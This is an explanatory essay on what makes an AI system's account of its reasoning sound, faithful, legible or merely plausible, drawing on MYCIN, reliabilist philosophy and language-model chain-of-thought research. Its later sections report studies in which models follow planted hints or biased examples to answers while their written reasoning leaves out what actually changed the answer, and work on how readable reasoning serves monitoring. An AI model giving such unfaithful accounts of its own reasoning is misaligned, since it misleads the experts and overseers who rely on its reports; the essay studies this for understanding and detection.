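# Explaining AI answers to human experts: why a correct account of reasoning differs from a good solution

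## What an account of reasoning is, and how it differs from a good answer

AI systems now offer experts diagnoses, chess moves, physics derivations and proofs of theorems. The output that does the task is the solution, and readers judge it only by its quality, such as whether the move wins or the theorem holds. Most systems can also give an account, which is whatever they present as the reasoning for the solution. Explainable AI, the research field that studies accounts, goes back to the medical expert systems of the 1970s, and its researchers still disagree about what a good account has to do. Some of the disagreement comes from imprecise terms. A doctor who asks for "the reasoning" behind a diagnosis may want a good argument for it, a record of what the machine did, or an explanation short enough to read between patients. A system can supply any one of these without the others.

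### One question and four accounts

A whole number above 1 is prime if its only divisors are 1 and itself. The number 91 is not prime, because it equals 7 times 13, but it looks prime to most people because it is odd, does not end in 5, and is not divisible by 3. If someone asks a system whether 91 is prime and it outputs "no", that answer is correct whatever account of its reasoning comes with it.

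A sound account of reasoning has true premises and steps that support the conclusion. Suppose a model correctly says that a number is not prime and explains, "its digits sum to 10, so it is not prime". The premise and conclusion are true, but the step is bad, because the same rule would reject 19, 37 and 73, which are all prime. Anyone who scores only final answers would give this account full marks. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues, 2026) reports 24 correct answers with an error in the reasoning among 237 physics solutions written by models. Models can also reason correctly and give the wrong answer. *A Reference-Free Score for Detecting Silent Reasoning Failures in Large Language Models* (2026) describes models that carry out a derivation accurately and then copy the wrong option from a multiple-choice list.

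The account "7 times 13 is 91" is sound, and anyone who can multiply can confirm it. It is also faithful if it correctly reports what actually produced the solution. If the system tried 2, 3, 5 and 7 in turn and stopped when it found that 7 divides 91, the account is faithful, though slightly abridged. If the system recalled from memory that 91 is not prime and worked out the multiplication afterwards, the reader has a rebuilt account, composed for the reader after the problem was solved. The words are the same in both cases, so a reader can establish soundness from the account alone but needs other evidence to establish faithfulness. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) treats how to measure faithfulness as an open question. Some researchers instead call an output faithful when it sticks to the user's input, and *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness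 in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) notes that many people confuse the two senses.

The account "I remembered it" may be faithful, but it doesn't justify the answer, because a memory can be wrong. A reader who accepts the answer anyway is relying on the system's record with other numbers, which is evidence from outside the account. The digit-sum account could also be faithful. If so, it is useful even though it is unsound, because a reader who knows the system uses that rule can expect a wrong answer on 19.

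An account is legible when a specified reader can follow and check it with the time and knowledge they have. Consider the argument "2 to the power 90 leaves remainder 64 on division by 91, and for a prime the remainder would be 1". This argument is sound and uses Fermat's little theorem to show that 91 is not prime without naming a factor. A number theorist can check it in a few minutes, but most other people would not know how.

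Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, grade a model's written reasoning on two scales. Legibility measures whether a person with the asker's command of language can follow the text. Coverage measures whether the text contains all the steps that a person with the asker's expertise would need to reach the same output. A reader who wants to check an account needs both. Complete reasoning in a language other than the asker's scores zero for legibility but can still earn full marks for coverage, and a muddled argument can earn full marks for legibility if it is clearly written.

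| Account given for "91 is not prime" | Sound? | Faithful? | Legible? | Plausible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Its digits sum to 10" | No, the rule also rejects 19 | Only if the system used that rule | Yes, to anyone who can add | To a reader who half remembers a digit test from school |
| "7 times 13 is 91" | Yes | Only if the system found the factors before answering | Yes, to anyone who can multiply | Yes |
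| "I remembered it" | No, it offers no argument | Yes, if the system did retrieve the answer | Easy to read, with nothing to check | To a reader who already trusts the system |
| "2 to the power 90 leaves remainder 64, not 1" | Yes | Only if the system ran that test | To a reader who knows the theorem | To that same reader, and to some who are merely impressed |

### Plausibility

The last column shows plausibility, the property readers most easily mistake for the others. An account is plausible when a reader finds it convincing, whether or not it is sound or faithful. The digit-sum account is somewhat plausible because it resembles a real test for divisibility by 3: a number is divisible by 3 exactly when the sum of its digits is. Applied correctly to 91, that test shows only that 91 is not divisible by 3, but a hurried reader may see the resemblance and assume the account is sound. Readers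 may likewise mistake a fluent story about "how I worked it out" for a faithful record, or smooth prose for an argument they have followed and checked.

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, describe a judge who sees a program's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and believes that the accompanying explanation reflects how the program reached it. They argue that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome in this case. They also describe an imaginary system that is supposed to highlight the words that mattered to its decision, but instead highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation when its answer is wrong. Users would do better at their task because sensible-looking highlights accompany right answers, but every explanation would be false. So a finding that people decide better with explanations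 does not establish that the explanations are faithful.

Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that human judgement should play no part in assessing faithfulness, because people who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. The argument is good, but it applies only to faithfulness. A reader can check the soundness of "7 times 13 is 91" without knowing anything about the model. The danger is that the reader will feel convinced and skip the multiplication.

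Some explanations exist mainly to convince. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) lists what people use explanations for: to learn for future decisions, to verify that the explainer is right, to correct the explainer, to assign blame, and to justify or persuade. In that paper's view, explainers have an incentive to be plausible, and designers who pursue plausibility in AI explanations face an ethical question.

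### Finding an answer and showing it to someone

In October 1903 the American mathematician Frank Nelson Cole gave a lecture without saying a word. On one side of the blackboard, he worked out 2 to the power 67, minus 1, and got 147,573,952,589,676,412,927. On the other side, he multiplied 193,707,721 by 761,838,257,287 by hand and reached the same number. Édouard Lucas had shown in 1876 that the number was not prime, but without finding its factors. Cole later said that finding them had taken him "three years of Sundays". His audience confirmed the result within the hour, but the work on the board did not show how he had found the factors.

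Finding an answer and explaining it are different tasks because only the explanation has to be understood by a reader. A search can use whatever works, including trial and error, lucky guesses, enormous tables or unnamed statistical patterns. It can run through a billion dead ends, losing only time. An account of the reasoning is for a person who has an hour to read it, can hold only a handful of things in mind at once, and knows the vocabulary of one field, so a complete log of the search would be useless to them even though it would be faithful.

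Cole's multiplication is a certificate, meaning evidence that makes a solution easy to check, however it was found. In *Certifying Algorithms*, McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues (2010) argue that programs for complex tasks should always supply one. In their scheme, a program returns its output with a "witness", and a separate, much simpler checker accepts or rejects the combination of input, output and witness. One of their examples is deciding whether the points of a network can be coloured with two colours so that every line joins points of different colours. If they can, the witness is the colouring. If they can't, the witness is a closed loop with an odd number of lines, since colours that alternate around such a loop must clash where it closes. The user does not have to know how the program found the loop, or that every network without a two-colouring contains one. She does have to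 see why an odd loop rules out two colours, as McConnell and colleagues insist, since a certificate that nobody can interpret would not serve its purpose.

McConnell and colleagues concede that for many problems nobody yet knows a suitable certificate. A diagnosis seldom comes with one. Even for primes, one answer is harder to check than the other. A single multiplication shows that 91 is not prime, but to confirm that 97 is prime, a reader has to try dividing by 2, 3, 5 and 7 and know why she can stop there (11 times 11 is already more than 97). Short certificates exist for large primes too, but reading them takes some number theory.

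Formal proof extends the idea to whole theorems. A person or a program writes the proof in a language such as Lean, and a small program checks every step against fixed rules. The checker is far simpler than whatever found the proof, so experts can examine the checker instead of the search. If the proof passes, the statement as written in Lean follows from the axioms. Someone still has to confirm that this statement matches the intended theorem, and passing the check doesn't explain why the theorem is true.

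### What training on final answers rewards

Many of the accounts of reasoning that experts now read come from language models. A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict the next word or piece of a word, and it builds its answers from these predictions. The text it writes on the way to an answer is called its chain of thought. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* traces the technique to 2022, when researchers found that models did better on simple logic and mathematics problems when prompted to think step by step. Starting with OpenAI's o1 in 2024, developers trained models to write a chain of thought without the prompt, because doing so improves answers. The text also reads like an account of the model's reasoning, but this is a by-product, and how faithful the account is is disputed.

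This training is reinforcement learning on final answers. The model attempts a problem many times, a program compares each final answer with the known correct one, and training makes successful attempts more likely. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls this approach reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards and says it removes the need for human feedback. *VerifyBench* (2025) describes checking against reference answers as the mainstream way to train reasoning models.

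The Chinese company DeepSeek published a detailed description in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). Its engineers trained a first model, R1-Zero, with a reward for correct answers and a reward for putting the reasoning and the answer between the proper tags, and placed no constraint on what the reasoning contained. They suspected that human patterns of reasoning would hold the model back. For each question the model wrote 16 attempts, and each attempt received a score relative to its group:

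score = (reward of this attempt − mean reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group

Suppose the question is whether 91 is prime, and 4 of the 16 attempts are correct. If a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so every correct attempt scores about 1.73 and every wrong one about −0.58. An attempt that used the digit sum gets the same score as one that found 7 times 13. Over many questions, the digit-sum rule would score lower because it gives the wrong answer for 19. Correct recall would not score lower, and neither would a sound method with a careless or garbled write-up. The procedure selects for methods that get answers right, and it improves the written reasoning only where better writing leads to more right answers.

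The accuracy of DeepSeek's R1-Zero on a set of problems from AIME, an American school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training, but its chains of thought were hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. For the successor model, R1, DeepSeek added a reward for keeping to one language, which made the text more readable but slightly lowered performance. This is one company's result on one aspect of readability, but it shows that the two aims can conflict. However, strong performance need not come with unreadable reasoning. When Emmons and colleagues graded R1's reasoning on hard problems that it had solved, it averaged 99% for legibility. Their grader was another language model, so that figure is only indirect evidence of what a person could follow.

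### Who the expert reader is

The expert reader, such as a clinician, structural engineer or mathematician, is an expert in the subject but usually not in AI. She knows the vocabulary, can test individual steps, and often has to answer for what happens if she acts on the solution. She also has little time, and she did not build the system. Two of the principles for explainable AI from the US standards agency NIST (2021) apply to her. Individual users should be able to understand an explanation (legibility), and it should correctly reflect the system's process (faithfulness). In the earlier draft, Phillips, Hahn and colleagues (2020) wrote that no single kind of explanation suits everyone. MeriTalk's *NIST Proposes Four Principles for Explainable AI* reported Phillips's similar comment to the press that what satisfies an engineer may not work for someone with a different background.

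In the case of 91, a layperson mostly wants to know whether to rely on the answer, and needs either something she can check on a pocket calculator or a reason to trust the source. A developer wants to know whether the system divided, remembered or added up digits, so that she can predict which other numbers it will get wrong. She needs a faithful account, even if it is ugly. A number theorist doesn't need to know how the system found the answer if the argument is sound. She would accept the remainder of 64, and for a number with hundreds of digits and no known factors she might have nothing better. A clinician often has no quick way to confirm a diagnosis, so she may care as much as the developer does about what the system relied on.

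People who weigh these needs differently arrive at four views of what an account must provide:

- A reliable answer is enough, and a reader with good evidence of the system's reliability needs no account at all.
- An account must be a true record of how the system reached its answer, because a reader who gets anything else is misinformed about what she is trusting.
- An account may be rebuilt after the fact, by the system or by anyone else, provided that it justifies the solution and its reader can check it.
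- An account must use concepts that an expert can think with, so that she can apply them herself to the next case.

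## The view that a reliable answer is enough

People often act on answers they cannot explain. A patient takes a tablet because trials showed that it works, though few patients could say how. People who hold that a reliable answer is enough want to treat AI systems the same way. They would test a system's solutions and, if enough are right, use the system whether or not it can explain its reasoning.

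### The argument from medicine

The philosopher Alex John London made this case for medical AI in 2019. He starts from an expectation, dating back to the ancient Greeks, that an expert should be able to explain why a recommendation is right. Structural engineers can usually do this, because they know what loads a bridge must carry and how its materials behave. Doctors often can't explain why their treatments work. They prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without understanding how it relieves pain, and they have used lithium to stabilise mood for half a century, though nobody is sure why it works.

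Plausible explanations have also hurt patients. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed that removing as much breast tissue as possible would make cancer less likely to return, but clinical trials eventually showed that it didn't. Many people expected large doses of vitamins to protect against cancer. Investigators stopped one trial early because people at high risk of lung cancer who took beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A were getting more cancer, and dying at a higher rate, than those who did not. London concludes that trial results are often more trustworthy than the theories meant to explain them. He adds that clinicians who adjust a treatment for a patient's age or other illnesses often rely on associations that nobody else can inspect. A hospital that insists on an explainable but less accurate system is therefore asking for something that its own staff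 often can't provide, and some patients will get a worse diagnosis. London calls a blanket preference for simpler models "a lethal prejudice" unless patients gain something in return.

He thinks hospitals need more than a high score before they trust a system. He thinks regulators should approve a system for particular tasks, much as they approve a drug for particular conditions. He also wants developers to test it on new patients against standard care, and someone to keep auditing it afterwards.

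London applies this to a neural network that estimated the risk of death from pneumonia. The network rated patients with asthma as less likely to die than other patients, which was correct in a sense, because hospitals sent asthmatics straight to intensive care and the extra care lowered their risk. The researchers preferred a less accurate model that they could read and correct. London replies that the network correctly predicted who would die under usual care, and that using it to decide who needs care would be the mistake. This is a fair reply, but further testing on the same hospital's records would not have exposed the danger, since the test cases contain the same pattern. A trial of the admission decisions could have exposed it, but might have harmed some asthmatic patients. Someone who knew how hospitals treat asthma could see the problem without a trial.

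### Computational reliabilism

London mainly asks what hospitals should use. Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, ask when a person is justified in believing a result she can't follow. They write about computer simulations, which have too many steps for anyone to inspect. Philosophers call a process "epistemically opaque" to a person who can't access and check all the steps that justify its result. If justified belief required checking every step, scientists would hardly ever be justified in believing a large simulation.

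Durán and Formanek's answer, computational reliabilism, adapts a theory by the philosopher Alvin Goldman, who held that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. Goldman compared such a process to a reliable espresso machine. A good cup from that machine today makes a good cup tomorrow more likely, whereas a good cup from a bad machine is luck. The drinker doesn't have to know how the machine works. Likewise, a researcher can be justified in believing a simulation's result if the simulation is reliable, meaning it gives trustworthy results most of the time.

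For Goldman it is enough that the process is in fact reliable. Durán and Formanek also want the researcher to have reasons for thinking so, and they describe four sources of such reasons:

- Verification and validation. Verification checks that the program correctly solves the equations it is supposed to solve, and validation compares its results with measurements.
- Robustness analysis, in which researchers build quite different models and see whether they agree. Two simulations of an epidemic in Italy, one of individual people and one of regional populations, closely agreed on when the epidemic would peak. Their estimates of how many people it would affect differed by 5 to 10%.
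- The history of successes and failures of the techniques that went into the program.
- Expert knowledge, which they consider weak evidence on its own because individual experts can be idiosyncratic.

A sceptic can ask why anyone should trust the validation method, and then whatever supports that method. Durán and Formanek admit they can't say where this chain ends. A defender might reply that people can remember breakfast without knowing that their memory is reliable, and that a reader who checks a proof line by line also relies on her memory and attention. So the problem does not count especially against machines.

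### What a clean test record establishes

Suppose that a system fails on each case with probability p, and that the cases are independent, so that one failure makes another neither more nor less likely. The chance that it gets through n trials without a failure is (1 − p)^n, which for small p is close to e^(−pn). To find the failure rate at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance, set this equal to 0.05:

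e^(−pn) = 0.05, so pn = ln 20 ≈ 3

p ≈ 3/n

If a system has had no failures in n independent trials, its failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. With 3,000 trials and no failures, the limit is 0.1%. The 95% confidence means that if the true rate were above the limit, a run of trials with no failures would happen less than one time in twenty.

The statistician Hanley published this "rule of three" in 1983. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues reminded surgeons of it in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), at a time when surgeons were reporting keyhole operations with no deaths or complications. The paper recommended the rule for series of more than 30 patients. A surgeon who has done 30 operations without a complication can rule out only complication rates above about 10%.

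A failure rate of 0.1% still allows 1,000 failures in a million uses. By the same rule, testers would need three million trials without a failure to support a rate below one in a million. The trials must also be independent. If a developer tests a system on 3,000 scans from only 30 patients, the scans might provide little more evidence than 30 independent trials would.

The limit is not an estimate of the failure rate. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002) warn in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* that people who use such limits in further calculations out of caution can make worse decisions. Suppose a hospital has an old tool that fails 5% of the time and a new one that had no failures in 30 trials. If it uses the limit of 10% as the new tool's failure rate, it will keep the old tool, even though nothing in the trials suggests that the new one is worse. The paper recommends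 combining the trial results with whatever else is known and using the whole range of likely rates.

### New cases, grave errors and answers nobody can score

The 3/n limit holds only for cases like those in the test. A face-recognition program may have an excellent record until a pandemic leads people to wear masks. *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms* (Durán, 2025) also discusses the Ariane 5 rocket, which was destroyed about 37 seconds after launch on its first flight. Its guidance software reused modules that had worked on Ariane 4. The old code failed when it tried to convert Ariane 5's higher horizontal velocity to a 16-bit whole number, because the value was too large. More successful Ariane 4 flights would have lowered the 3/n limit without making Ariane 5 any safer.

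Failure rates also don't measure how bad each failure is. The philosopher Paul Humphreys argued that a single error can be serious enough to stop calling a system reliable, even if it barely changes the error rate. Durán's example is a program that almost always identifies the right suspect from a photograph and then picks out an innocent person.

Durán answers by separating random errors from systematic ones, which he proposes to do by running the program again under similar conditions. If it repeats a grave mistake, the mistake is probably systematic, but if the mistake was a one-off, the user may attribute it to bad luck and still consider the program reliable. For systematic errors, he limits the claim of reliability to certain conditions, so the face-recognition program might count as reliable only for uncovered faces. Both proposals are sensible, but a flight can't be repeated with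 a rocket that has exploded, and nobody can write a condition about masks until someone realises that masks matter.

A person deciding whether to use the program also has to weigh the harm its errors would do. If one false identification does as much harm as 10,000 correct ones do good, the program must fail less than once in 10,000 cases to be worth using. By the rule of three, showing this takes 30,000 trials without a failure. This standard still judges the program by its results, but it requires much more testing.

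Testing is hardest when nobody can score the answers. Durán and Formanek concede that in climate science, validation data are scarce and researchers have to rely more on expert knowledge. Sometimes scores exist but measure the wrong thing. *Beyond Transparency* (Durán, 2026) describes a neural network that two computer scientists, Wu and Zhang, trained to sort more than 1,850 identity photographs into "criminal" and "non-criminal". It was right about 95% of the time. When they retrained it on random labels, its accuracy fell to 48%, which they took as evidence that it was not simply memorising the photographs.

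Durán still calls the system unreliable. Criminality depends on law and social circumstances, and neither the program nor the research around it contained any serious idea of what it is. The labels recorded only whether a person had a conviction or was wanted by the police, so a high score on them gives no reason to believe that a face reveals whether someone is a criminal. This seems right, but it means reliabilists still need some explanation. They don't need to know how the network works, but somebody has to understand the subject well enough to judge whether the test measures the right thing.

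### Whether accurate systems lead to better decisions

A person, such as a doctor or recruiter, usually makes the final decision using the system's output. Buijsman (2026) argues in *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability* that even people who care only about outcomes should therefore want explanations, because an accurate but opaque system can worsen the result that the person and the system reach together.

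In one experiment he cites, participants judged whether hotel reviews were deceptive. They first answered alone, then could change their answers after seeing the output of a system that was right 86% of the time. Their final answers were right 53.9% of the time, compared with 55.5% for people who had no help. When they disagreed with the system, they kept their own answer 72% of the time, though they would have been right far more often if they had always copied it.

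Some people rely too much on an AI system. In a study of 181 professional recruiters who assessed 44 job candidates, those with an 85% accurate system did worse than those with a 75% accurate one. The recruiters with the more accurate system spent less time on the task and made fewer clicks, which suggests that they had stopped paying attention.

It is less clear that explanations fix this. Buijsman acknowledges that the common kinds, such as lists of the features that most influenced an output, have made little or no difference in experiments. He adds that participants who saw them were no better at predicting what the system would do, so the explanations had probably failed to explain anything. His reading is reasonable, but it leaves the benefits of real understanding mostly untested. The better evidence comes from a few studies in which researchers designed explanations to make the system's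 answers easier to check. People relied less on wrong answers and performed better overall. In another experiment, people solved puzzles with a chatbot that gave answers with or without explanations. Those who got no explanations relied on it more and kept relying on it after it began to make more mistakes.

Buijsman's other argument concerns what happens after a bad decision. Durán describes a patient whom a program called NarxCare wrongly flagged for drug misuse because her pets' prescriptions were listed under her name. Someone in her position can correct the record if she learns what data the program used. But if the data are right and the program weighed them badly, she needs to know something about its reasoning before she can contest the decision. Engineers trying to prevent further mistakes have a similar problem. They can sometimes work out the cause from the outputs alone, as when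 Tesla's driving software mistook the full moon for an orange traffic light, but subtler mistakes are harder to diagnose. Buijsman admits that knowing the cause may not be enough, because engineers have few ways to change a network besides retraining it.

A reliabilist can accept all of these findings and say that the researchers measured the wrong thing. If doctors will use a system, testers should measure how well doctors do with it. London already asks for trials that compare systems with standard care, and Durán now calls the whole arrangement of people, practices and software "reliable". Buijsman agrees that if that arrangement gives better results despite an opaque system, its outcomes give no reason to object to it.

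The reliabilist can also change what the people do. In a Swedish breast-screening study, one radiologist and an AI system examined each case independently, in place of the usual two radiologists, and a flag from either led to further tests. This saved work and detected more cancers. Buijsman also describes a health insurer that automatically pays claims the system scores highly enough and passes the rest to employees, who decide without the system's help. Every customer whose claim is rejected can then ask a person for the reasons. He approves of both arrangements because nobody has to keep deciding whether to overrule a machine.

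The person using an AI system may be the only one who notices that conditions have changed, which is a reason to keep her involved even though removing her would be simpler and the hotel-review result makes it tempting. But she has to follow the system well enough to know when to step in, and operators of an automated steel rolling mill struggled to do that in the 1970s. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, a 2025 review, concludes that the case is compelling against black-box medical systems that act on their own, but not against every medical system that lacks an explanation.

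### Where the view is strongest

Judging by results alone is most defensible when a reader can check each answer easily and completely. Anyone who multiplies 7 by 13 can see that 91 is not prime, even if the system that supplied the factors is usually wrong. For much the same reason, some mathematicians accept a theorem on a formal check alone, once they are satisfied that the formal statement matches what they meant. A diagnosis can rarely be checked this way, so the reader has to rely on the system's track record.

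An AI system's track record is a good guide to its future accuracy only while conditions stay stable. An insurer that sees the same kinds of claim every month, and keeps checking a sample of the claims it pays, can reasonably expect next month's error rate to resemble this month's. A hospital that changes its scanners or begins to treat a different population has less reason to expect past results to hold, and should test the system again.

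Whether a reliable answer is enough also depends on whether the reader wants anything else. A chess player who needs the best move in one position can take it from an engine with an excellent record. If she wants to play better without the engine, the move alone may not teach her much.

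## The view that an account must record how the answer was reached

People who have to correct a system, contest its decision or predict its next mistake need to know how it reached its answer. A justification written afterwards may be sound and still lead them to the wrong part of the system, so on this view an account has to be faithful to the reasoning that produced the answer. Early medical expert systems came close to this, because their programmers could print the reasoning directly from the rules the system had used.

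### Reading an explanation off MYCIN's rules

Researchers at Stanford University built MYCIN in the early 1970s to identify the bacteria behind severe infections, such as meningitis, and to recommend antibiotics. It contained about 600 if-then rules based on medical experts' knowledge. It gave most conclusions a number for the strength of the evidence.

MYCIN used backward chaining, working back from the question to the facts. Suppose the goal is to identify an organism. The program collects every rule that could settle the identity and tries them in turn. Rule 003 requires the organism's category, so finding the category becomes a new goal. Rule 037 can supply it if the organism has a certain staining result, is rod-shaped, can live with or without oxygen, and did not infect the patient in hospital. No rule can settle that last point, so the program prompts the doctor for it. If she answers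 that the patient caught the infection elsewhere, Rule 037 gives evidence of strength 0.8 for the enterobacteria, a family that includes *E. coli*, and the program goes back to Rule 003.

While it did this, MYCIN stored each goal, the rules it had tried for that goal, and whether each had succeeded. Scott, Clancey and colleagues describe in *Methods for Generating Explanations* how two commands used this record. Instead of answering the question about the hospital, the doctor could type WHY. The program then printed the goal it was working on (the organism's category), the parts of Rule 037 it had already established, and the part that depended on her answer. A second WHY moved up one level and showed that the program needed the category to identify the organism by Rule 003.

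HOW worked in the other direction, showing where a finding came from. If the doctor asked how the program had concluded that the organism could live with or without oxygen, it named Rule 027 and gave the strength of the evidence. If she asked where the staining result came from, it printed "You said so" and the number of the question she had answered.

These accounts were faithful because the program displayed the rule it had used. Scott and colleagues thought that a system like MYCIN needs the same or similar knowledge to an expert's but need not imitate an expert's reasoning, and they did not claim that MYCIN thought like a doctor.

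### What MYCIN's record left out

William Clancey, who worked on MYCIN, tried to use its rules to teach medical students through a program called GUIDON. He was surprised by how little MYCIN's explanations could help a student. *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, an edited version of his 1983 article, gives the example of a rule against prescribing tetracycline to a patient under 8. If MYCIN rejects the drug because of this rule, a student who reads the rule learns the true reason for the decision, but not that tetracycline settles in growing bones and permanently blackens the teeth.

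A doctor who doesn't know the reason for a rule can't tell when to break it. If she knows that a drug is ruled out for children because it harms their teeth, she can weigh that harm against a dangerous infection that no other drug would treat.

MYCIN lacked the justification because it could prescribe correctly without it. The drug affects teeth in much the same way in every child, so MYCIN did not need to work through the steps each time. Doctors also seem to apply rules without going through the justification. When Clancey's group asked physicians to justify rules they believed and followed, the physicians often couldn't, or answered so slowly and tentatively that they were clearly not reporting steps they had consciously taken. A faithful record of a doctor's thinking might therefore lack the justification too.

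Some of MYCIN's true explanations would have been useless. A student might ask why the program considered alcoholism before steroids, expecting to learn something about diagnosis. MYCIN did so because it tried rules in numerical order, and alcoholism appears in Rule 535 and steroids in Rule 543. The rules were simply numbered in the order people had entered them.

Wallis and Shortliffe describe a similar gap in MYCIN's rule for treating serious *Pseudomonas* infections with two antibiotics, carbenicillin and an aminoglycoside. The rule leaves out the reason for combining them, which is that they work better together. An expert knows this already, but a novice may need it to understand the decision.

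Adding the missing steps is not simple, because each step has further steps behind it. An explanation of the tetracycline rule soon reaches chemical bonding. Clancey proposed choosing the steps to suit the reader's purpose and knowledge, and he thought most readers would be satisfied once they heard about the effect on teeth. Ten years later, Clancey (1993) called such justifications "post-hoc design rationales" in *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"*. They don't prove that a rule is correct, but they help later readers see why someone wrote it and how to improve it.

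So a faithful record may not justify the answer. An expert who thought that MYCIN had recommended the wrong drug could still use the record to find the rule responsible, but she would need to know some medicine to decide whether the rule was wrong.

### Models that people can read directly

In 2019 the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued that people should stop explaining black-box models in high-stakes decisions and use interpretable models instead. Developers often explain a black box with a second, simpler model that imitates its outputs. Rudin objects that the simpler model must be wrong somewhere, because if it always matched the black box, nobody would need the black box. If it matches in 90% of cases, the explanation is wrong for one case in ten, and the reader doesn't know which. Even when the two models agree, they may use different information.

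Rudin answered the usual objection, that black boxes are more accurate, by arguing that simple models often do about as well when the data consist of meaningful entries, such as a person's age or number of previous offences. In one of her examples, a list of three if-then rules about age, sex and previous offences predicted rearrest about as accurately as COMPAS, a commercial program that American courts have used to estimate the risk of reoffending. Anyone can apply those rules by hand, so the account and the computation are the same. London's complaint about "a lethal prejudice" concerned readable models that are less accurate, and Rudin thinks people too readily assume a loss of accuracy.

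A list of rules can still have the tetracycline problem. A 19-year-old man can see that the list predicts his rearrest because he is young and male, and he can object if the age used is wrong. But the list doesn't include the reason his age and sex should count against him.

Nobody has built a large language model that a person could work through in this way. Readers can see a model's chain of thought, but it can be convincing whether or not it matches how the model reached its answer, so researchers have to test it. Jacovi and Goldberg, who argued for separating faithfulness from plausibility, also warned against classing accounts as simply faithful or unfaithful, since almost any readable account will be unfaithful somewhere. They proposed asking how faithful an account is, and for which models and inputs.

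### Planting a hint

One common test checks whether the chain of thought mentions something that the researchers know affected the answer:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again, adding a remark such as "an expert thinks the answer is B".
3. Keep the questions on which the model changes its answer to B.
4. Count how many of those chains of thought mention the remark.

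Suppose the model switches to B on 50 questions and mentions the expert in 10 of them. In the other 40 it gives other reasons for B and leaves out what changed its answer. Models sometimes change their answers by chance, so a careful tester also repeats the original question to see how often that happens.

In 2023, Turpin and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 with two kinds of hint. One was a remark in the question that suggested an answer. The other, less obvious, was a set of worked examples in which the correct option was always A. The models followed both kinds to wrong answers. In the worst case, the suggested answer lowered GPT-3.5's accuracy on a set of 13 tasks by about 36 percentage points. The pattern of As caused a considerably smaller drop. The models' chains of thought argued for the wrong answers without acknowledging the hint.

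Those models are now obsolete, but Chen and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic found the same problem in 2025 in models trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length. When these models used a hint, they often mentioned it less than 20% of the time. More reinforcement learning helped at first, but the improvement levelled off. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), which reviews this and other work, describes reasoning models as more faithful than earlier ones but "far from perfect".

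Researchers can also find unfaithful reasoning without planting anything. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) describes work by Arcuschin and colleagues, who looked for contradictions. A model might answer "yes" both when asked whether X is greater than Y and when asked whether Y is greater than X. If it gives an argument each time, then something other than the arguments probably decided at least one of the answers, perhaps a tendency to say yes. *Position* (2026), a paper on training models to be consistent, describes another method, in which researchers change the factors in the question that the chain of thought called decisive and see whether the model's behaviour changes as the chain implied.

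A failed hint test shows that the account left out a cause, which matters even when everything in the account is true. Suppose a referral letter mentions that the family doctor suspects pneumonia, and a model that was given the letter argues for pneumonia but cites only the X-ray. A hospital doctor who reads the argument may think she has two independent opinions when the model's partly repeats the family doctor's.

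### Cutting and corrupting the text

Lanham and colleagues, also at Anthropic, asked in 2023 whether models used their chains of thought at all. They cut the text off after each step in turn and made the model answer. If its answer after two steps is the same as its answer after ten, the last eight probably made no difference. They also put a mistake into one step, let the model continue from there, and checked whether its final answer changed. How much the models relied on the text varied greatly between tasks. On most of them, larger and more capable models relied on it less.

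Later experiments found more text that models could do without. In 2024, a group at New York University showed that rows of dots could work in place of a readable chain of thought. Quanta Magazine reports that a 2025 study of openly available reasoning models, by researchers at Northeastern University and the University of California, Berkeley, found that between 30% and 60% of the steps had little effect on the answers to mathematics questions. Removing half of the steps barely reduced performance.

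These tests do not settle whether a model's text correctly describes its reasoning. If the model gets the right answer without the text, the text may still be a true description of a calculation it did internally, or it may describe a different one, as when a model adds in another way and then describes schoolbook addition. If a mistake in the text changes the answer, the text affected the result, but the model may not have used the words in the way a reader would understand them.

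Researchers can also change the model instead of the text, by making it unlearn the knowledge behind one step and checking whether the answer changes. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* compares such tests with tests that alter the text and finds the two "related but asymmetric". A developer who trains a model to do better on one kind can't assume it will do equally well on the other, so a single faithfulness score is hard to interpret.

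### Mazes and borrowed reasoning

Checking thousands of chains of thought is difficult in ordinary language because it is often unclear whether a step is valid. Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem in *Beyond Semantics*, a study from Arizona State University, by training small models to find paths through mazes on a 30 by 30 grid. Each training example contained a record of a search by A*, a standard path-finding method, followed by the path it found.

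A* explores the maze one square at a time and always continues from the square with the lowest value of

f = g + h

Here g is the number of steps taken from the start, and h is the distance still to go if there were no walls. A square 4 steps from the start, with the goal 3 columns across and 4 rows up, has f = g + h = 4 + 7 = 11. The record lists each square as the method reaches it and finishes with it, with its g and h values. A program can therefore check whether a model's record is a valid A* search and whether it leads to the path the model gives.

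Models trained on correct records found more paths than models trained only on solutions, but they often gave a correct path after an invalid record. Valmeekam and colleagues then paired each maze with the search record from a different maze. Models trained on these irrelevant records did about as well as those trained on correct ones, and they did better on unfamiliar kinds of maze. The researchers also applied reinforcement learning that rewarded correct solutions. Accuracy rose, but the records did not become more valid, and in some cases they became less valid. The Arizona State researchers call this unsurprising in *Position* (2025), because such training usually ignores the content of the intermediate text.

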